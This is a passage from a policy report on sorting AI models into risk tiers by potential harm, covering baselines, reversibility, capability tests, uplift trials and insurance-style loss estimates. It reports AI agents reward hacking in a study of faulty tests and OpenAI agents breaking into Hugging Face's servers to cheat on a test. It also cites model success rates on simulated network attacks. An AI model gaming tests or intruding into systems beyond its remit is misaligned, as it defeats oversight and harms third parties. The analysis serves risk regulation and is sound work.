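|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |

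AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The shortest figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that Amazon's Ergo, another open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of Epoch's scores are based on only a few tests.

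A smaller incremental consequence doesn't mean that people are safer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. Another model that could do the same would add almost nothing under a post-AI baseline, which includes what existing models can already do, but Firefox's more than 200 million users would be no safer.

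When the baseline for comparison keeps rising, the total risk could grow exponentially, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological threats by using a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three developers with independent 80% chances. If these are chances of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% without one of the developers. Each developer could therefore say that it adds only about three percentage points of risk.

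Some companies' frameworks already allow a version of this argument, letting the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Strict limits on one model achieve little if attackers can download an equivalent, so there may be good reason not to block its release. Oversight of the developer should still continue, because its next model may be well ahead of anything attackers can download.

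The comparison matters less when the assumed failure is the model's own action. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which developers lose control of a model have no real non-AI baseline. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on its own initiative, the harm to the hospital is the same whether or not other companies' agents could have done it.

### How many people and systems the model reaches

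The number of users is a good measure of reach for only some failures. The harm from a repeated error grows roughly in line with the number of users. Misuse may take only one customer, and the harm depends on how many targets that customer can attack. The harm from a model's own actions depends on which systems it can get into, even if it has no customers, as was the case with OpenAI's research model.

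Counting users or copies can also understate the harm if copies of a model influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report any problem they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

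In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

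Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating first spread, cheats made up 30% of agents in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. All 3,055 agents followed the rules on the networks' second problem.

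These results don't directly measure deaths or financial losses. All the tasks were programming problems, no one outside the experiments could be hurt, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Someone classifying AI systems can't use the 94% figure to estimate the harm from a deployed model, but the study is a good reason not to assume that a thousand copies will behave like one copy tested a thousand times.

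### Whether anyone can reverse the release

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version helps only the users who choose to install it. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

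Reversibility changes the consequence by changing how long the harm lasts:

total harm = harm per month × months until it stops

Suppose criminals use a model to steal $20 million a month. If the developer cuts off their access after three months, the total is $60 million. If they have their own copy and use it for five years, the total is $1.2 billion, which would exceed California's billion-dollar threshold if the law counted all the thefts as one incident.

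But giving a developer credit for withdrawing its model is much like giving a dam owner credit for evacuating a town, because both depend on someone noticing the problem first. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. A cautious assessor could treat a hosted model as reversible but assume the developer takes weeks to react. If the assumed failure is theft, the model counts as irreversible however the developer releases it. The shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face incident, would also do little about a copy on a thief's computers.

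### How far-fetched a scenario may be

Under FEMA's approach, people classifying dams consider only realistic failures, while the Department of Energy makes it hard to dismiss any failure that is physically possible. A rule as strict as the department's could put every capable model in the top tier, because disaster scenarios are easy to invent and hard to prove impossible.

FEMA's threshold of one expected death would cause a similar problem, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably give someone fatally bad advice. FEMA ignores the occasional passer-by for much the same reason. California's much higher threshold avoids the problem.

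A rule that is too relaxed would exclude real dangers. By late May 2026, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Earlier that year, many people would have called it far-fetched that agents working on separate tasks would set up their own message board, share what they learned and break into another company to cheat on a test.

One workable test would be to include a scenario if every step has happened or researchers have demonstrated it, even if nobody has seen the whole sequence. By June, that test would probably have included a break-in like the one in July. It would still miss dangers without a precedent, such as the novel weapons in Anthropic's higher threshold, which would need separate treatment.

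Someone also has to think of a scenario before anyone can judge it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models.

### One model in two tiers

Imagine that a developer hosts a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and hasn't published its weights. Criminals want to use it against an accounting program that 20,000 firms run, and each break-in would cost a firm $100,000. Suppose the top tier starts at $1 billion of added harm and the middle tier at $100 million. These figures are all invented, since estimating the harm realistically is a separate problem.

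| | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed failure | Criminals steal the weights | Criminals open an account; theft is too far-fetched |
| Safeguards | The criminals remove them | Monitoring detects the attack |
| Reversal | Nobody can withdraw the stolen copy | The developer closes the account |
| Firms attacked | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Comparison | 2,000 firms attacked without AI | 15,000 firms attacked with the best open-weight model |
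| Added harm | 18,000 × $100,000 = $1.8 billion | None, because the open-weight model would do more damage |
| Tier | Top | Bottom |

Both classifiers did the arithmetic correctly. A regulator would have to make these choices in its rules, because a developer classifying its own model has a reason to prefer the lenient ones.

Changing only the comparison moves the model one tier for either classifier. If the strict classifier compares it with the best open-weight model, the added harm falls to 5,000 × $100,000 = $500 million, and the model drops to the middle tier. If the lenient classifier compares it with a world without AI, the added harm rises to 2,000 × $100,000 = $200 million, which also puts the model in the middle tier.

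Open-weight models may have caught up six or seven months later. A strict classifier who compares the model with them would then find no added harm and move it to the bottom tier, even though a thief could still use it to attack all 20,000 firms.

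## Estimating how much harm a general-purpose model could do

The strict and lenient classifiers disagreed about which failure to assume, but both accepted that a break-in would cost a firm $100,000. A real classifier would have to estimate that figure, how many firms the criminals could reach, and how often their attacks would work. Testers can measure a model's abilities, researchers can work out how those abilities could lead to damage, and insurers can estimate the losses from a hypothetical disaster. A regulator could also score each model on a few indicators, much as bank supervisors do with banks, instead of estimating losses.

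### Tests of dangerous ability

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They give this version a task that resembles an attack and count how often it succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to control.

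| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The test produces a success rate, which still has to be converted into an estimate of deaths or dollars. The rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails with the smaller budget might pass with a larger one. GPT-4o was tested only with the smaller budget. Every model also starts with the same access to the network, so the test doesn't measure how well it could break in from outside.

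Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Two successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding less than 5% of the time after it failed all ten runs, but a model that succeeded 25% of the time would have about a 1-in-18 chance of failing all ten.

### Trials of how much a model helps people

An assistance trial compares people who can use a model with people who can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a real laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models of the time with the safety filters switched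 off, while the others had only the internet.

Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models may still have helped a little. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

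The range is wide because so few people finished the core tasks. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing them. The researchers also warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph to one, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

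The effect is much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. A trial of novices can therefore understate the danger from an agent that does the work itself.

Amazon has since run a larger trial on a newer model, though it tested only written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans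 without knowing how each had been written. The researchers counted the help as material only if it raised some grade significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met that test. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and a repeat test found no material help from the model. Someone who classifies the model without giving credit for safeguards would use the earlier result. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess whether they would work. The lower of the two expert panels' average estimates was a 21% chance of mass casualties for the radiological plans made with the model, and 2.6% for the biological ones.

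Smaller trials can be hard to interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either a pre-release version of Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The novices who used Beam scored lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The developers conclude that neither model gives novices meaningful help, but the trial was too small to establish this.

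Trials like these estimate how much a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds, not how many people a successful attack would kill. Suppose 2 in 1,000 attempts would succeed without a model. If the ratios from the laboratory trial applied to a whole attack, about 3 in 1,000 would succeed with a model under the central estimate, and about 5 in 1,000 under the upper estimate.

The increase counts toward a consequence-based tier if the classifier assumes only that someone has attempted an attack, but not if the classifier assumes that the attack has succeeded, because the increase doesn't change the death toll of a successful attack.

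### From ability to damage

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how a failure could develop and how much damage it would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn it into a workbook for AI systems. An assessor works through these steps:

1. List the system's abilities, areas of knowledge and access to tools, and consider how each could cause harm.
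2. Trace each path from the system to its effects on society, using test results and expert judgement.
3. Place the likelihood and the severity of each harm in broad bands, for example one band for each factor of ten.
4. Combine the bands into a report card, with the reasoning and assumptions written down.

Bands suit the evidence because an assessor may have good reason to expect hundreds of deaths rather than tens of thousands, but be unable to defend a figure of 300. They also keep likelihood and severity separate until the last step. Someone classifying systems only by consequence could drop the likelihood bands, which would leave something close to Kaplan and Garrick's list of hazards. They would then need another rule for excluding far-fetched scenarios, because the likelihood bands also reduce the influence of remote ones.

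The evidence behind each band is the weak point. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but nobody can break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates. The assessor therefore has to rely much more on judgement.

Chin maps similar paths without attaching numbers. The maps cover six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, and describe each along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional. They can help a classifier find scenarios, but not rank them by damage. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Chin classes the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although the victims of a biological attack would mostly be outsiders.

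Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do attach numbers. They model nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, with the same basic formula:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts by each × chance of success × damage per success

Only some of these inputs belong in a consequence-based estimate.

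| Input | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Attackers, and attempts by each per year | Likelihood, although the number of targets in a single campaign is part of its consequence |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Likelihood if the assumed failure is a successful attack; part of the consequence if it is an attempt |
| Damage from a successful attack | Consequence |

An attack's chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of its steps. Suppose criminals can get into a network through either a phishing email, which works 30% of the time, or a software flaw, which works 40% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%. The criminals then have a 50% chance of spreading through the network and a 60% chance of locking its files, so the whole attack succeeds 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 17% of the time. A model that raised the chance of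 spreading from 50% to 80% would raise the total to 28%.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how these inputs would change as AI models passed harder tests. Each expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, then revised these after discussing them with the others. A computer drew repeatedly from the revised ranges to produce a range for the total.

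Each expert had to make fifty estimates for a single scenario, so the researchers had an AI model simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios. Where they could compare the two, the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single input accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. In the other two, the expected loss fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which cut off the largest losses and lowered the average. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, including the damage from an attack, than about chances of success. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

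### A yearly total for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula to estimate how much cybercrime a model would add worldwide. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that losses would rise by $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Access controls would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with unrestricted access to bring the increase down to $1 billion a year.

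Apart from the $500 billion baseline, most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The total also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI prevented half the increase in common crimes such as phishing, the total would fall to about $43 billion. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) says it is still unclear whether the newest models will help attackers or defenders more.

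The $67.9 billion is of limited use for a consequence-based tier because it depends heavily on how often attacks happen. Nearly three quarters of it comes from many small crimes. California's billion-dollar threshold applies to a single incident, and most of these crimes would fall far below it.

Anterola and colleagues don't give a figure for biological attacks. They divide an attack into six stages and note that existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with some of the later, physical stages, where the potential consequences are greatest.

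### Disasters priced by insurers

Insurers can start by assuming that a disaster has happened and then estimate what it would cost. The US Treasury has them do this for terrorism every year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

The Treasury's insurance office first writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The office specifies the crash coordinates and assumes that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then estimate the losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. A contractor combines these estimates and sends the Treasury anonymous totals. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

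All but the smallest insurers in this market must take part. More than 700 companies did so in 2017, by one estimate, and the programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind combining invented scenarios with insurers' calculations. It argues that analysts otherwise tend to infer future disasters only from past ones, which is a serious handicap when the record of AI failures is so short.

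The output is a price for one precisely described event, and that price may change a lot if the cloud service is down for a month instead of a week. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could set off others and become much larger than most terrorist attacks. Insurers also know most about the kinds of loss they cover. The price alone isn't enough to assign a model to a tier, because someone still has to decide whether that model could cause the event.

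Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has estimated how much two scenarios would cost the world economy over five years. AI could plausibly make both worse, although neither is specifically about AI. Each estimate is an average across three levels of severity. The average for the first scenario comes from *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023), and its range comes from PropertyCasualty360's *Cyberattack on major payment system could cause $3.5T loss, Lloyd's says* (2023).

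| Scenario | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a major payments system | $2.6 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Pandemic | $7.3 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $41.7 trillion |

For the pandemic, Lloyd's also gives an "expected loss" of $396 billion, which is the economic loss multiplied by the chance of the event. That implies a chance of about 2.9% over five years (396 ÷ 13,600). A consequence-based classifier would use the $13.6 trillion loss and ignore the $396 billion. The $13.6 trillion is an average weighted by how likely each severity is if a pandemic happens, and a consequence-based estimate can include such conditional probabilities.

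Insurers have begun to publish scenarios for AI itself, mainly to work out which policies would pay. A list from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) includes an AI-controlled water system that contaminates the supply. Hinton (2026) reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM name four scenarios, including an outage at a critical AI provider. The analytics firm CyberCube made a grid that matches six families of AI event with eleven types of policy, but it left every square for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

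Some losses may be too large for insurers to cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the potential risks are bigger than the insurance industry itself, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*. Insurers could still estimate such a loss without promising to pay it. Governments may also supply scenarios for such estimates. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved drills for AI cyberattacks on banks that resemble the catastrophes insurers already model, according to Sellers (2026) in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

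### One cyberattack, three estimates

To see how uncertain an estimate for a single model might be, return to the accounting program that 20,000 firms run, and assume that criminals have stolen the model and are using it to attack those firms. The added loss is:

firms attacked × share of attacks that succeed × loss per firm × share of the loss due to the model

The last input removes the damage that the criminals would have done anyway. The low and high success rates are those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in the network test. The low loss per firm is close to the average loss of about $19,000 reported in complaints to the FBI in 2024. The other inputs are guesses. In the last column, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

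| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added loss if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms attacked before a fix | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | $120 million to $600 million |
| Attacks that succeed | 20% | 40% | 60% | $150 million to $450 million |
| Loss per firm | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $60 million to $3 billion |
| Share due to the model | 50% | 75% | 90% | $200 million to $360 million |
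| All four together | $8 million | $300 million | $10.8 billion | |

In the earlier example, the middle tier started at $100 million and the top tier at $1 billion, so the low estimate puts the model in the bottom tier, the middle estimate in the middle tier and the high estimate in the top tier. Leaving out the probability of failure, which here is the chance that criminals steal the model, hasn't made the answer precise.

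The loss per firm accounts for 54% of the total spread on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that are multiplied together. It varies fifty-fold, while the number of firms varies five-fold, the success rate three-fold and the model's share less than two-fold. The loss per firm is also the only input that can move the model into the top tier by itself.

The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If the inputs vary independently and each range covers 90% of a lognormal distribution, the added loss has a 90% chance of falling between about $30 million and $2.7 billion. That range is roughly 80-fold instead of 1,350-fold, but it still covers parts of all three tiers.

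If researchers ran the network test thousands of times and learned the exact success rate, the range would narrow only from about 80-fold to about 70-fold. If they instead learned the average loss per firm from insurers' claims records, it would narrow to about 8-fold. For this scenario at least, a regulator would learn more from insurers than from further tests by the developer.

### A score built from indicators

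A regulator could avoid dollar estimates by giving each model points for features that tend to make a failure worse. One possible score uses four indicators:

| Indicator | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, with safeguards removed | Completes few steps of a test attack | Completes about half the steps | Completes the whole attack at least once | Completes most attacks |
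| Access to tools | Text only | Runs code in isolation | Uses the internet | Controls payments or machinery |
| Reach | Under 10,000 users | Up to 1 million | Up to 100 million | More |
| Time to replace it | Under an hour | Up to a day | Up to a week | Longer |

Adding up the four scores lets a model's popularity make up for its lack of dangerous abilities. A research model that completes most test attacks (3) and uses the internet (2), but has almost no users (0) and would be easy to replace (0), gets 5 points. A writing assistant that has limited hacking ability (1), runs code in isolation (1), has 200 million users (3) and could be replaced within a day (1) gets 6, so it ranks above the research model.

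A better method is to score two kinds of failure separately and use the worse one:

attack score = ability + access to tools

dependence score = reach + time to replace

The research model now gets 5 for attack and 0 for dependence, and the assistant gets 2 for attack and 4 for dependence. If 0 to 2 points is the bottom tier, 3 to 4 the middle and 5 to 6 the top, the research model is in the top tier and the assistant is in the middle.

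This score treats every step as equally important and gives no credit for safeguards. It ignores the number of users when scoring an attack, because one criminal may be enough. Unlike a bank's score, a model's score doesn't change when another model improves, because the levels are fixed amounts. The ability scale covers only cyberattacks, so a regulator would need another scale for biology.

The score has the same weakness as the one for banks, since no data show what loss 5 points corresponds to. Small judgements can also decide the tier. If users needed a week rather than a day to replace the assistant, its dependence score would rise to 5 and it would move to the top tier.

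### Whether people would agree on a score

A score is useful only if different people give the same model similar scores. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, tested four classification schemes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The 361 participants, recruited online, read short descriptions of real AI systems, such as a missile defence system and a program that plays the board game Go, and made 1,831 classifications. Aiken counted a system's label as consistent if at least 65% of the people who classified the system chose that label.

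Under the two best schemes, people were consistent on only 44% and 51% of the labels. They found a system's impact easier to judge than its autonomy. Under one of these schemes, they agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems but on the autonomy of only two. They did better when they had a written summary of the levels. The wording of the levels also seemed to matter. The best of the three simpler schemes classified systems by whether they act, decide or only perceive, rather than by whether their autonomy is high, medium or low.

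The participants were members of the public working from short descriptions. Only 11 government officials responded to a separate version, too few for Aiken to report their results. Trained inspectors with test results should agree more often. But most of the systems in the study had one clear purpose, and classifications varied more when a description didn't specify a use. A general-purpose model has no single use, so people might find its impact harder to judge than that of a missile defence system. A regulator could at least define each level by something an inspector can check, such as the number of completed attacks, and have several inspectors score the same models before imposing duties based on the results.

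### Setting a minimum tier

These methods are better at showing that a model belongs in at least a certain tier than at showing that it belongs no higher. As Caputo and colleagues pointed out, a test result is only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A trial in which novices get little help is also only a lower bound, since more skilled users might get much more. A regulator can therefore raise a model's tier when it passes a test of a dangerous ability, but should be reluctant to lower the tier when it fails one.

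Anterola and colleagues reach a similar position. They make a strong claim only about unrestricted public access, where the added loss stays above $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline for cybercrime, which gives about $13.6 billion. That check doesn't cover the uncertainty in their other assumptions. Whether restricted access would bring the loss below $1 billion depends on which figures they use.

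Under their proposed minimum, which doesn't use the dollar figures, a model would need stronger safeguards once testers could distinguish its rate of complete attacks from zero. The computing budget and number of runs would be fixed in advance. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with their method, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%. Requiring it to be above 1% would fix this, because a model would then need at least two successes in ten.

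The tests can distinguish models that differ widely in ability. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-4o's 1.7 steps and Claude Mythos Preview's six complete attacks, even allowing for the smaller budget. Loss estimates are much less precise. A tier would have to span at least a hundredfold range of losses to contain the estimate for the accounting program, and even then only if the estimate fell near the middle of the tier. Two tiers with a minimum based on tested ability are therefore easier to defend than several tiers based on estimated losses.

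For biology, even the minimum depends on judgement. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept classifying Claude Opus 4.7 as above that threshold as a precaution. Natural Resources Wales is similarly cautious about reservoirs when the evidence is poor.

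## Whether AI tiers should leave probability out

The loss estimate for the accounting program covered parts of all three tiers, even though it left out the chance that criminals steal the model. A regulator that wanted tiers based on risk would have to estimate that chance. It would have good reason to try, because two equally capable models aren't equally dangerous if one developer guards its model well and the other doesn't. Most of the arguments for leaving probability out are about whether the regulator could get a useful estimate.

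### Measuring the chance of failure

Scotland's reservoir regulator leaves probability out because the industry has no agreed way to estimate it, and aviation regulators set no failure rate for software because the testing would take far too long. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* why estimates are especially difficult for AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on models and expert judgement. Researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The evidence is also split, since companies know what their AI systems can do and governments know more about who might want to misuse them.

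One objection to leaving probability out is that consequences are uncertain too. If a regulator accepts an 80-fold range in estimated losses, it seems inconsistent to reject probability for being vague.

A risk estimate combines uncertainty about the loss with uncertainty about the chance of theft. Suppose that chance could be 100 times higher or lower than the best guess, which is a 10,000-fold range. If the two errors are independent and lognormal, multiplying the loss by the chance widens the range from 80-fold for the loss alone to about 27,000-fold. The uncertainty about losses is also easier to reduce, because insurers' claims records could narrow it a lot. No such records exist for estimating the chance of a kind of theft that has never happened.

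The argument for leaving probability out is much weaker for common crimes. Police and insurers see thousands of phishing attacks, so they can estimate their frequency as well as their cost. The argument is strongest for rare catastrophes, which are the main reason to have a top tier.

### Very small probabilities

A developer might claim to have shown that its model has only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The actual chance has two parts:

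chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a catastrophe would have a 1-in-1,000 chance if it did:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

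A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff have every reason to be careful, but they give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. Yet experts offer extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses the danger from physics experiments, reports that a physicist speaking at Oxford mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

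Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a one-in-a-billion estimate is more likely to mean that the true chance is higher than lower, because almost any other number is higher. Correcting for possible flaws hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

Another objection is that no evidence could be good enough, because any argument might be flawed. But a second, independent argument helps a lot. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. Independence may be hard to achieve for AI, because two arguments that a model is safe could both depend on the assumption that it isn't hiding its abilities.

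The same reasoning applies to consequences. A developer's claim that its model could never help kill more than 50 people depends on an argument that might be flawed. Testers can at least challenge it by trying to make the model do more.

A regulator could also set a floor for probability instead of ignoring it. British nuclear guidelines once did this for software, by refusing to credit any program with fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands. If an AI regulator used a similar floor, all models with claimed probabilities below it would be assigned the same probability, so they would be ranked by consequence alone, just as if probability had been left out.

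### A chance that depends on the tier

Suppose a model has a 1-in-50 chance of being stolen each year, but only a 1-in-1,000 chance while outside experts audit its developer's security. A regulator that relies on the lower figure might move the model down a tier and end the audits. The chance would then rise to 1 in 50, and the model would belong in the higher tier again. English reservoirs pose the same problem, because inspections may partly explain why their dams so rarely fail.

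The regulator could avoid this loop by always using the chance of failure without oversight, which is 1 in 50 in this example. But nobody can observe that number while the audits continue, and stopping them to find out would be reckless. Using that number would also give the developer no credit for a good audit, so the tier would lose much of what probability was supposed to add.

Consequence-based tiers have a similar drawback. A developer could spend $100 million on security and stay in the same tier as a careless competitor.

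Some improvements would still lower the tier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they can't. A model can help with weapons partly because its training data covers relevant topics. Feakins and colleagues think there is too much data to remove this ability completely. But a developer that removed enough data to make the model much less able to help would have a good case for a lower tier, just as the operator of a nuclear building would if it shipped out most of the plutonium.

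If tiers leave out probability, the regulator needs to reward better security and filters with something other than a lower tier. It could ask for fewer repairs or let the developer release the model more widely. Anthropic's framework already works somewhat like this, since safeguards affect who can use a model but not which capability threshold it has reached.

### Who supplies the estimates

A developer knows more than anyone else about its own security and safeguards, so a regulator would probably rely on it for much of the probability estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that this would give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, which would be hard to challenge because they are subjective. They suggest that regulators check the estimates and require outside assessors. Companies could also split the estimate for a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring a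 pathogen and releasing it, and ask different people to assess each one.

Developers would also supply much of the evidence about consequences, including test results, and they have the same reason to slant it. However, a regulator can repeat a test of what a model can do, but has no similar way to check an estimate of how many thieves will try to steal the model.

### The American chemical-facility programme

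The United States has tried adding probability to a tier system that had largely left it out. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began sorting sites that held dangerous chemicals by how attractive they would be to terrorists and how much harm an attack could cause. Sites had to report if they held at least a set amount of any of 322 listed chemicals. Officials reviewed about 40,000 sites and judged about 4,400 of them high-risk. By January 2013 they had assigned final tiers to 3,495 sites, with 117 in the top tier and 1,932 in the bottom one.

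The tiers were supposed to combine the consequence of an attack, the threat (the likelihood that someone attempts it) and the site's vulnerability (the likelihood that the attempt succeeds). *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that they mostly reflected consequence. The Department treated every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or security. About 90% of the sites were in a tier because terrorists might steal their chemicals. For these sites, the Department did not estimate the threat. It assumed that terrorists had stolen the chemicals and used them where they would do the most harm.

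Officials asked sites about their fences, guards and computer security, but left the answers out of the tiers because they found that owners overstated some weaknesses and understated others. They also thought that analysing the threat of theft might not be worthwhile, because they couldn't predict where a thief would use the chemical. They considered vulnerability later, when they reviewed each site's security plan and inspected the site, and they didn't expect to change a site's tier when its security improved.

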